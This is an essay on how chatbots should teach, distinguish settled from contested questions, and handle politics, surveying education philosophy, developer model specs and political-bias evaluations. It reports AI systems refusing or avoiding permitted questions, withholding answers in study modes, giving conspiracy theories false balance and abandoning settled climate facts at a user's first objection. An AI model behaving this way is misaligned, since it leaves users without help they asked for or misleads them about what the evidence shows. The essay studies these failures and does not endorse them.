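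### Teaching people who only wanted the answer

A pupil comes to a chatbot to learn, but other users may only want an answer. A café owner whose sandwich costs £4 to make may ask what to charge so that a fifth of the price is profit. The answer is £5. A common mistake is to add 20% to the cost, which gives £4.80. If customers are waiting and the chatbot asks her what she thinks "a fifth of the price" means, it has replaced her aim of setting a price with the aim of teaching her.

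Askell and Carlsmith give the example of someone who wants working code and has no wish to learn programming. In that case, the right response is to write the code. Liu and colleagues would presumably agree, but they criticise AI systems for almost never declining to help. They point out that a good mentor eventually notices that a student who keeps bringing coding problems isn't learning to code, and stops solving them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the student and the mentor have agreed that the student should learn, whereas most people who ask a chatbot for code have made no such agreement.

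Whether someone is using a skill or forming one, a distinction Fan draws, depends on both the person and the subject. An experienced programmer may be using a skill when she writes a database query and forming one when she opens Trio for the first time. People are more likely to welcome unrequested teaching when they are forming a skill that they will need again, but a request often doesn't contain enough information to determine this. For example, "Solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5" could come from a pupil avoiding her homework, a parent checking it, or a teacher writing the answer key.

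People may also not realise how much learning they are giving up. If users consistently believed they were learning when they weren't, there would be a stronger case for a model to step in. The evidence is mixed but doesn't favour much interference. The programmers with the assistant reported learning less than those without it, and they had learned less. Among Contractor and Reyes' students, those allowed to use AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those not allowed to use it overestimated the effect. Someone who knows they will learn less may still take the answer before a deadline, but people make similar choices about sleep and exercise, and are generally entitled to.

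Not every skill is worth keeping. Few people miss being able to work out a square root by hand. It is more worrying when people lose the skills they need to check the AI. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in finding errors, which is what a programmer must do when a model writes faulty code. If that code runs a hospital's booking system, her competence affects patients, and her employer may reasonably insist that she learn the library even if she would rather not.

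Much of the conflict disappears if the chatbot gives the answer and teaches as well. It can tell the café owner "£5" and add that dividing the cost by 0.8 works for any item on the menu. She can ignore the method or use it to price everything else herself. If a user says she is preparing for an exam, the chatbot can reasonably ask her to try the problem first, because that serves her stated purpose. If she then says she has tried for half an hour and wants the solution, the chatbot should show it.

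### Study modes and who switches them on

Developers have mostly let users choose between being taught and being given the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that replies with guiding questions, hints and quizzes. It ran on a system prompt rather than a separately trained model, and OpenAI warned that its behaviour could be inconsistent between conversations. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), ChatGPT would remind a student who asked outright for the answer that working it out is a better way to learn, but the student could turn the mode off mid-conversation and ask again. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported that Claude's learning mode, which began as a product for universities, works similarly and is just as easy to turn off.

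A voluntary learning mode respects users' choices, but it is likely to attract those who need it least, because students who want to understand the material will switch it on and those who just want to finish will not. Schools and parents may therefore want a say in its use. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, announced that Google was bringing its own learning mode, Guided Learning, to Search and Google Classroom, and changing the controls it offers schools. TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* praises a ChatGPT feature that withholds what teenagers ask for. Overriding a 14-year-old's wish for the answer is easier to justify than overriding an adult's, since schools set homework so that pupils will learn from it.

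Evidence that these modes work is still thin. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for two exams using either study mode or ordinary online sources such as Google Search and YouTube. Students using study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into their study time, their results were indistinguishable from the other students'. No group used ChatGPT with study mode switched off, so the trial can't show whether guiding questions teach more than plain answers do.

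Guiding questions work for the equation because everyone who understands it agrees that x = 17, so the tutor can lead the pupil to a known answer. If she asks whether her country should raise the minimum wage, equally skilful questions could lead her to whichever conclusion the model is biased towards, and she would think she had reached it by herself.

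## What makes a question contested

A chatbot tutor can fairly steer a pupil towards the solution of an equation but not towards one side of the minimum wage debate, so it needs a way to tell the two kinds of question apart. Disagreement alone is a poor guide, because people disagree even about settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

Schoolteachers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Philosophers of education call teaching "directive" when the teacher aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and "nondirective" when the teacher only wants them to understand the arguments. They have proposed three main criteria for deciding which questions to teach nondirectively.

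### Three criteria

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Charles Bailey proposed this criterion in 1971, according to Bertucio's *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (2016). It is easy to apply because it requires only a poll. But Robert Dearden objected in 1981 that even the shape of the Earth would become controversial if enough people asserted a different one, even without any grounds. Bertucio mentions a Californian school assignment that asked pupils whether the Holocaust had happened, which the criterion would permit because Holocaust deniers exist. The criterion also wrongly excludes some questions that have no established answer, because they are too remote from daily life for many people to argue about.

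Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion instead. A question is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without those views being "contrary to reason". By "reason" he meant the knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed so far.

Michael Hand took up this criterion in 2008. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) summarises his argument that education aims above all at rational thought and action, so teachers should encourage pupils to accept a claim if, and only if, the evidence for it is adequate. On this view, a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree suggests that agreement matters more than evidence. Hand adds in *Moral education in the community of inquiry* that presenting a well-justified moral standard as an open question is "tantamount to deception".

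Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith replied in *The Controversy Over Controversies* that a pupil whose teacher sets a maths problem and withholds the answer doesn't conclude that there is no answer. Tillson accepts this in *When to Teach for Belief* (2017) and defends the criterion on narrower grounds. He imagines a doctor who knows that smoking causes cancer but has never told a patient who smokes, because the patient never asked. Tillson thinks people who know the truth have a duty to volunteer it when a false belief could do serious harm. His argument is therefore stronger for questions about vaccines than for questions about the far side of the Moon.

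David Archard raised the main objection to the epistemic criterion itself, pointing out that sincere and careful people may never agree on which reasons are good. Hand (2026) surveys nearly two decades of objections in *Revisited* and still defends the criterion.

Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democratic state, such as equal freedom, entail no answer to it. This would make women's right to vote a settled question and the ethics of eating meat an open one. Hand rejects the criterion because it relies on a distinction meant for deciding which values the state may enforce, whereas a teacher who calls something wrong is giving advice. No government should punish someone for breaking a promise to a friend, yet Hand counts keeping promises among the standards that people have decisive reason to accept.

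Public values also change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which public morality once condemned as a threat to the family and now permits. Under the political criterion, teachers would have taught one answer with confidence and later the opposite one.

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a looser political test, under which pupils should practise the debates that matter in public life even if one side is irrational. Voters need to know the arguments they will hear, but parliament can still dispute a question that the evidence has settled. A chatbot can report both the political dispute and the fact that the evidence has settled the question.

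### Six test cases

| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Contested | Settled: no | Outside its scope |
| Are people warming the climate? | Contested | Settled: yes | Outside its scope |
| Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment? | Contested | Contested | Outside its scope |
| Is abortion wrong? | Contested | Contested, though some on each side deny it | Contested, unless public values include a right that decides it |
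| Who has the better claim to Kashmir? | Contested worldwide, less so within one country | Contested | Contested |
| Does God exist? | Contested | Contested, though some on each side deny it | Outside its scope |

The strongest point in favour of the epistemic criterion is that it separates the vaccine question from the minimum wage question. The behavioural criterion can't separate them because its result is the same in every row.

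The political criterion doesn't help classify most of the questions on the list. Applied literally to questions of fact, it would make all of them contested, because no commitment to freedom or equality entails anything about, for example, vaccines. Tillson describes a combined position that avoids this by following science where there is a scientific answer and the community's agreement on moral and political matters. This position works well for vaccines but offers little help with the existence of God.

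Abortion shows how much the political criterion depends on what counts as a public value. In 2016, Anders and Shudak listed abortion among the rights that the US constitution protected, but still considered it controversial because people had reached opposing views through reasoned thought. The Supreme Court withdrew that protection in 2022. If constitutional rights define public values, the ruling changed the status of the question without changing the moral arguments.

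India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. Which government controls which part is settled, and anyone can check it. Who has the better claim depends on history, treaties and the wishes of the inhabitants, and people don't agree on how to weigh these. Other territorial disputes may have clearer answers. A government that seizes a neighbour's land and then asserts a right to it creates a dispute, but neither the seizure nor the assertion is a good reason to accept its claim.

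Hand thinks reasonable people can accept or reject many religious claims because the evidence for them is ambiguous. Trevor Cooling, in *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), criticises Hand's criterion for neglecting fairness and diversity, which matter to pupils whose families hold beliefs that a teacher might dismiss as unreasonable.

### Mixed questions and changing evidence

Dearden distinguished four sources of controversy. There may be too little evidence, as with the minimum wage's effect on jobs. People may accept the same considerations but weigh them differently, like the voters who agreed that an increase would help 98 workers and put two out of work. They may disagree about whether a consideration is relevant at all, as when only one of them thinks a foetus's potential to become a person matters morally. Or they may see the world in entirely different ways, like a believer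 and an atheist. Dearden thought these were progressively harder to resolve. More studies might settle the question about jobs but would do little to resolve a disagreement between a believer and an atheist.

Many questions that look purely factual also involve values. "Is this vaccine safe?" is one, because "safe" means that the risks are acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million doses cause 2 serious reactions and prevent 1,000 equally serious illnesses. Someone would reject the vaccine on these figures only if they considered a reaction more than 500 times as bad as an illness. Hardly any reasonable person would, so the question is settled even though it contains a value judgement. If the same doses prevented only 3 illnesses, anyone who considered a reaction more than 1.5 times as bad would reject the vaccine. The question would then be contested, even if everyone accepted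 the numbers.

A chatbot can also mistakenly treat a question as settled or contested because a related question is. The fact that people are warming the climate doesn't settle whether a country should tax petrol, since a tax also raises questions about cost and fairness. Fierce disagreement about the tax is also no reason to hedge about whether people are warming the climate.

Dearden defined reason by what people have worked out so far, so a question can move from contested to settled. His example was the far side of the Moon, about which people could reasonably argue until they had the means to check. The question of whether vaccines cause autism has also moved. When a 1998 paper suggested a link, waiting for more research was defensible. Large studies then found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Text from those decades contains both the early worry and the later answer,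 so a model trained on it needs to give the later answer more weight.

Settled questions occasionally reopen. Anders and Shudak cite the Copernican revolution, plate tectonics and the campaign against slavery, where small groups challenged what was accepted as public knowledge. A chatbot that treated those questions as closed would have been wrong, as nearly everyone else was. But it could still have given its reasons, which challengers would need in order to show where they fail.

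### Disagreement among experts and among the public

Under Anders and Shudak's "theoretic criterion", a question is suitably controversial for a classroom if it matters in pupils' lives and experts disagree about it. The philosopher Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, similarly distinguishes disputes by who disagrees. Disputes between experts and a large part of the public are persistent, emotional and of public concern, while disputes only among experts usually have none of these features. How angry people get about a question is therefore weak evidence about whether the answer is known. Vaccines arouse far more anger than how the dinosaurs died out, though the evidence on vaccines is much clearer.

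Tillson also relies on expert consensus, because neither teachers nor pupils can assess most of the evidence themselves. Like Goldman, he thinks agreement carries more weight when people reach it independently, but he concedes that we can't expect full independence, since climate scientists, for example, work together. He also accepts that consensus can lag behind knowledge. Darwin's theory divided experts at first, but Tillson thinks Darwin may already have known it was true.

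Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask why another person's dissent should matter. An epistemic peer is someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who split restaurant bills in their heads and have equally good records. One evening, one calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should then treat the two answers as about equally likely.

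In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends giving a peer's judgement the same weight as one's own. Suppose two equally good judges watch a horse race, and one sees horse A win while the other sees horse B win. If the first judge stayed 70% confident in A, he would have to treat the disagreement as evidence that he was the better judge. After enough such races, he could convince himself that he was better without checking a single result, which is absurd.

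On this account, dissent matters because it suggests that a person may be mistaken, but it is reliable evidence of a mistake only if the dissenter is about as likely as that person to be right. Two economists who have studied the same data and have similar records should each become less confident when they disagree about jobs. An epidemiologist needn't become less confident about autism because a thousand people who have read none of the studies disagree, especially if they got the idea from one another.

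Elga considers the objection that his view is spineless because thoughtful people, who have clever friends on every side of most political questions, would have to suspend judgement on nearly all of them. He answers that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too. Each therefore already thinks the other's judgement on these questions is poor, and doesn't count the other as a peer. This lets both keep their convictions, but it can't help anyone who has to classify the question from outside, because each side says the same about the other. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* concludes that nobody can impartially assess who is a peer.

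Christensen's work also raises a problem for Dearden's definition. He imagines two doctors with the same evidence about a patient. One thinks theory A is 65% likely and the other thinks it is 35% likely, because they weigh simplicity and fit with the data differently. If A is true, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't admit that 35% is just as well supported and still prescribe the treatment. If he is right, someone who recognises that the opposite view is equally reasonable should become less confident in their own. A contested question of fact would then be one on which the evidence doesn't justify confidence in either answer. This is probably a better definition for a chatbot, which would have to assess the evidence rather than decide whether the people on each side are reasonable.

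### Settled questions treated as open

False balance means presenting a settled question as if the evidence were evenly divided. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) looked for it in seven chatbots between October and December 2024. Posing as someone "casually curious", they asked each chatbot 5 to 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, such as the claim that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Four concerned recent news, such as the claim that Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election.

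Most replies described the theory and countered it with facts. Grok's "Fun Mode" did worst, often giving conspiracy theories equal standing with verified information. On the claim of a rigged election, it replied that the truth "remains elusive". Google's Gemini avoided 36 of the questions altogether, mostly on politics. Leading questions, such as why the CIA killed President Kennedy, didn't make the chatbots less likely to counter the theory. They did so in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones.

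The Kennedy assassination stood out because all the chatbots tended to be non-committal about it and to entertain several possibilities, whereas they usually rejected the theories about 11 September. FitzGerald and colleagues list the Kennedy theories among those that are "comprehensively debunked", but they also suggest that the chatbots hedged because many questions about the assassination are still open. Some of the hedging may therefore have been accurate, depending on the question, but a gap in the records doesn't make it as likely as not that the CIA killed Kennedy. One reply that they criticise mentioned the CIA before Lee Harvey Oswald but added that there was no concrete evidence of its involvement. Since the question was about the CIA, that reply is at most a mild case of false balance.

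The models in the audit are now old, and nobody in it challenged their answers. In the UNESCO and University College London study, which tested newer models, every model gave way at some point when challenged about the climate, usually at the first objection. In effect, the models treated a settled question as contested because one person disagreed.

### Who should classify the questions

For a chatbot with users in nearly every country, the developer usually decides which questions to treat as settled. Dearden saw why this is difficult. Serious people may disagree about whether a question is controversial, with one side regarding the answer as known and the other regarding it as open. Same-sex relationships are an example. The disagreement can continue at each level:

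1. Are same-sex relationships wrong? People disagree.
2. Is that question contested? Hand says no, because there is decisive reason to reject the rule against them. Many religious people say the matter is open, or settled the other way.
3. Which criterion should decide whether it is contested? Philosophers disagree about that as well.

Dearden wondered whether a vote or a panel of experts could end such a regress, or whether it would come down to who had the power to enforce a view. The result of a vote depends on who takes part. India has more than five times as many people as Pakistan, so Indians would decide a joint vote on whether Kashmir is contested. Someone has to choose the experts, which is fairly easy for vaccines and much harder for abortion, where people dispute whether moral experts exist. The political criterion assumes a liberal state, but many users don't live in one. If a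 developer applied local public values instead, its chatbot might treat a gay user's equality as beyond dispute in one country and as an open question in another.

Bertucio thinks the problem is worse than Dearden realised. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that opponents in modern moral debates reason from premises they have no shared way of comparing. If so, anyone who declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference, and the epistemic criterion becomes the behavioural one, with the majority or the loudest people deciding. In 2008 Hand answered a similar objection from Archard by saying that conscientious people agree, for good reasons, on many important questions, including moral ones. Bertucio doubts this, given how people argue about abortion, euthanasia and torture.

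Bertucio's argument is persuasive about abortion but much less so about vaccines. Parents who distrust vaccines can still agree that comparing autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children is a fair test. When people agree on how to test a claim, a developer that calls the question settled can point to more than its own opinion. Some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, are also about as settled as any question can be, even though no experiment could answer them.

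Rules about disagreement often cause problems when people disagree about the rules themselves. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that a rule of always moving towards the views of those who disagree gives incoherent advice when people dispute that rule. He concludes that a sensible version of the rule makes an exception for itself. Christensen said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspected he was a bit more confident in his own theory than he should be according to that theory. A chatbot developer likewise has to hold some standard fixed to apply it, but it can publish the standard, give reasons for it and revise it when critics find a mistake.

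*Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* warns that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one. A developer whose staff mostly live in one city and vote the same way runs the same risk. Reviewers from other countries and political traditions could catch some of the errors. These reviewers would not agree on every classification, but Dearden noted that people usually agree that a controversial question is controversial. Many Indians and Pakistanis think the other side has no case on Kashmir, yet hardly any of them would deny that the two countries dispute it.

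## What a chatbot should say on contested questions

The question "Should the voting age be 16?" is contested under all three criteria. Many people disagree about it, both sides have reasonable arguments, and a commitment to freedom or equality doesn't settle it. A chatbot can respond in four main ways.

| Option | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Refuse | "I can't discuss political questions. Your election office may be able to help." |
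| Survey the positions | "Supporters argue that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, and will live longest with the results. Opponents argue that most still depend on their parents and have little experience of adult life." |
| Survey them and weigh the evidence | The same, plus: "Some opponents also expect few of them to vote. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and studies there found higher turnout at 16 and 17 than at 18 to 20. That weakens this objection, but it doesn't settle whether they should have the vote." |
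| State a view, with reasons | "I'd lower it, because people should have a say in laws that bind them, and the Austrian evidence is reassuring. Someone who thinks the vote should come with full adult responsibilities could reasonably disagree." |

Weighing the evidence can help one side more than the other, as it does here. The third reply still isn't persuasion, as long as the model would have reported low turnout just as readily. The second reply would leave a user who already worries about turnout with an objection that research has weakened, even though the reply looks more balanced.

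### Four roles for a teacher

Schoolteachers face the same choice. In 1986 Thomas Kelly, an American education researcher, described four roles that a teacher can take on controversial issues.

Under exclusive neutrality, the teacher keeps contested issues out of the classroom. The argument for this is that families of every political persuasion send their children to the school, and none agreed to have a teacher influence their children's politics. A chatbot company with customers in every party could make a similar argument for refusing to discuss these issues. Refusal also makes sense for some practical questions, since a wrong registration deadline could keep someone from voting and the election office has the right one. But a user who asks about the voting age and gets no answer misses both the arguments and the Austrian studies. The company also has to decide which topics count as political,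 and people will disagree about its choices.

A teacher who practises exclusive partiality leads pupils to the position she thinks is right, and may leave out the opposing arguments. This is easiest to defend when the audience knows it is hearing one side. A political party can reasonably run a chatbot that argues for its manifesto, just as it prints leaflets. In a classroom or from a general-purpose chatbot, people expect a fuller account and cannot easily tell what is missing.

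With neutral impartiality, the teacher makes sure that pupils hear a fair account of the competing views and keeps her own to herself. Pupils can't simply copy her, and those who would have disagreed with her are more likely to speak up. But she may present one side better than the other without realising it, and pupils who don't know her opinion can't allow for that. A model can have the same problem if its training gave it a slant.

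Kelly preferred committed impartiality, in which the teacher says what she thinks and why, gives other views a fair hearing, and welcomes criticism of her own. Pupils see that someone can hold a firm opinion and still treat opponents fairly. They can also allow for her opinion when they judge how she describes the debate.

This works less well for a chatbot. A pupil has several teachers, who probably disagree, whereas one model may give the same opinion to very many people. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment readily followed wrong answers, so users may also find it hard to treat the model's opinion as one among many. And a model's stated view may change with the wording of the question, in which case the user can learn little from it about how the model might slant its other replies. The third reply in the table therefore seems a better default for a general-purpose chatbot than the fourth.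 It is less clear what the model should do when a user has read the survey and asks, "But what do you think?"

### What the developers want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), in the chapter "Seek the truth together", prohibits the model from steering users to pursue its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints selectively or refusing to discuss a controversial topic. OpenAI regards refusal as an agenda because it "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That seems too strong for a question such as the voting age, where a refusal leaves the user's opinion unchanged, but it fits a subject that someone is trying to suppress. OpenAI's example is the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Both refusing to discuss the massacre and giving a pleasant history of the square that omits it count as violations.

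OpenAI asks its models to take an "objective point of view" by default, and what that means depends on the question. A model should follow the evidence on whether the Earth is flat. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. In effect, OpenAI treats some moral questions as settled and asks for impartiality on the rest.

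Under the 2025 text, the model should also give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These two criteria can conflict. Suppose 70% of a country's voters oppose letting 16-year-olds vote, while most of the research supports it. A 300-word reply based on public opinion would give the opponents 210 words, while one based on the research would give them far fewer. The text doesn't specify how to combine the two criteria, so the model has to use judgement.

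If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one approved reply is that it has no opinions on the subject but can present several perspectives. If a user insists that it pick a side in a debate, it is allowed to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. But users can ask for a one-sided argument. When someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should argue for taxes, and replying that the user is entitled to their opinion counts as a failure.

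Companies that build on the model can also change the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells a user flatly that it doesn't believe in the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A user's protection therefore depends partly on whose website she is using. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI allows companies so much freedom. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

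OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. 林 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, that the model should still answer objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular viewpoint. OpenAI also said its models don't yet fully follow the new rules. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He judged them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

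Anthropic describes a similar default in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, stay factually accurate, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. For example, an opponent of votes at 16 should think that someone on her own side could have written Claude's case against the policy.

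These rules apply on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers who build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. So both companies have stricter rules on balance for their own chatbots than for the products other businesses build on their models.

The two companies differ in how they explain why a model won't give its opinion. OpenAI's sample reply denies that the model has one. Anthropic has trained Claude on a statement that it is generally happy to offer views, but that it isn't its place to do so on subjects such as abortion or gun control. Anthropic's version may be easier to defend, because a model can have measurable leanings whether or not anyone calls them opinions. Anthropic has also trained Claude on a statement that it shouldn't push people to challenge their perspectives. Taking this too literally could discourage Claude from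 telling an opponent of voting at 16 about the Austrian turnout figures, so the rule about accuracy has to take priority. Anthropic calls the training experimental and regularly revises the statements.

Google, xAI and Meta have published less on this subject. In describing its approach to the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should offer a range of views when a user asks for its opinion without sharing their own. xAI has published system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, since May 2025. In a July 2025 version, xAI instructed Grok to find sources representing all parties. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, which is itself a position on which sources deserve trust.

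When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics. It said it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides, and reported that refusals on such topics had fallen from 7% with an earlier model to under 2%. Anyone can download Llama 4 and retrain it to change Meta's defaults.

### Measuring even-handedness

A single reply is weak evidence of bias, because nobody can see how the model would have treated the other side. Anthropic therefore tests models with paired prompts:

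1. Researchers choose a disputed topic and write two matching requests from opposing sides, such as one for a persuasive essay in favour of a Republican health policy and one for the Democratic alternative.
2. The model answers both.
3. A second model, the grader, compares the replies. It checks whether they are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
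4. The grader also records whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused.
5. The researchers average the results over all the pairs.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested six models for even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal. The comparison wasn't perfectly fair, because some models ran with their usual system prompts and others, including GPT-5 and Gemini, ran without one. The ranking matters less than the method now, because all six models are old.

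The other two measures are needed because an even-handedness score doesn't show how often a model acknowledges opposing views or refuses requests. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies and Grok 4 in 34%, though their even-handedness scores were almost the same. A model can treat both sides equally by adding caveats to both essays or to neither. Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, the highest rate of the six models and well above the figure Meta had published. The two companies used different questions, so both figures may be right.

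A model that grades its own developer's products invites suspicion. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. But high agreement is easy to reach when most pairs pass. The six scores average 89.5%. If two graders each passed that share of pairs at random, they would agree on

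0.895² + 0.105² ≈ 0.81,

or about 81% of pairs. So 92% is better than chance, but less impressive than it sounds. Two models can also agree because they learned the same slant from similar text.

The average also doesn't show the direction of any bias. If the score is roughly the share of pairs that a model passes, a model that scores 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350. Its score is the same whether those failures favour the two parties equally or all favour one. The test covered mainly American politics and only single replies, so it could miss a slant that builds up over a conversation.

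Paired prompts can also reward the wrong model when the facts are settled. Suppose one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other asks for evidence that they don't. An honest model will give a much stronger reply to the second, and a grader looking for equal strength would mark it down for the difference. A model that invents studies for the first would score well. Paired prompts therefore work only if researchers first exclude questions that aren't really contested.

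OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores single replies instead of comparing pairs. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question describes border policy as racist militarisation, and the charged conservative one describes an invasion. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each reply for five kinds of bias.

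| Kind of bias | Invented example on the voting age |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's viewpoint | "Your so-called 'worries' about maturity are common among older voters." |
| Amplifying the user's slant | "Yes, it's outrageous how they silence the young!" |
| Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I'd lower it to 16." |
| Covering one side more, though the user didn't ask for that | Four arguments in favour and one against |
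| Refusing without a valid reason | "I can't discuss elections." |

The third row makes the test favor some of Kelly's roles over others. A model that followed his committed impartiality would lose points no matter how fairly it treated the other side, so someone who agrees with Kelly would read part of the score as measuring reticence.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased. The models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. When the models showed bias, they usually stated an opinion as their own, covered the issue unevenly or amplified emotion.

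OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. But most replies have nothing to do with politics. If, for illustration, only 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. At 2.5 billion messages a day, up to 250,000 replies a day could be biased.

This method depends on someone's idea of a good answer. OpenAI wrote example answers to illustrate its standard and used them to check the grader, so a slant in those answers could skew the scores unnoticed. OpenAI began with American English and left out web search, where the choice of pages can introduce bias. If a search about lowering the voting age to 16 returns only campaigners' websites, even a fair summary of them will be one-sided.

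Both tests come from companies with products to sell. *SpecEval* (2025) offers an outside check, using 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against their developers' own published rules. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions but worse at avoiding political manipulation. Describing every side is evidently a different skill from declining to produce propaganda for one. This kind of audit doesn't test whether the rules are fair, and a developer with undemanding rules could score well more easily.

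Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' replies to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave replies that more people found neutral and trusted.

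People can notice faults, such as a condescending tone, that a grader might miss because it shares them. But people can't notice the omission of a fact they have never heard, and they may perceive an accurate reply as slanted if the facts suit one party. What they consider centrist also depends on where they live. A reply about public health insurance that sounds left-wing in Texas might sound unremarkable in Norway. A developer that adjusted its model until nobody perceived a slant could end up hiding inconvenient evidence, and users would trust the model more as a result.

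### Whether neutrality is possible

The tests disagree partly because people disagree about what neutrality is. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no chatbot can be completely neutral. They think a chatbot can't avoid taking some kind of position on every political topic, and that doing nothing can also favour a side.

The debate over the voting age shows how this happens even in a careful reply. The model first has to choose its terms. "Children" makes votes at 16 sound absurd and "young citizens" makes them sound overdue. "16-year-olds" is better, but still leaves open whom to compare them with. Next, the model chooses which positions to include. Presenting 16 and 18 as the two options leaves out people who would lower the age to 14, or lower it only for local elections. Finally, it chooses the evidence. Turnout in Austria, where 16-year-olds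 can vote, helps supporters, while research on teenage impulsiveness helps opponents, and no rule determines how much space each should get.

Fisher and colleagues add a technical reason: a model picks up slants from its training text and from its raters, a few of whom may slant it on purpose. A developer can't just measure the bias and subtract it, because people disagree about what neutral standard to measure it against.

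They propose approximating neutrality, and borrow from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The term "16-year-olds" is more neutral than "children", though it may not be perfectly so, and a reply that mentions local elections is fairer than one that doesn't. The techniques they discuss include refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views, being open about a reply's slant, and having models with different outlooks.

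This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that because perfect neutrality is impossible, a developer might as well take sides. People still want fair judges even though every judge has a background. The reply is less helpful when two kinds of fairness conflict. A chatbot could give supporters and opponents 150 words each, or it could give more words to the better-supported claims, and each choice is more neutral in one respect. The developer has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and can then tell users what it decided.

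Variety among models would help only people who use more than one. Someone who picks the chatbot that shares her politics may get a more slanted source than if every developer had aimed for the middle. Being open about slant has a drawback too, since most readers would soon get irritated if a chatbot began its reply about the voting age with a paragraph on its own possible biases.

### What governments demand

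On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires developers not to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

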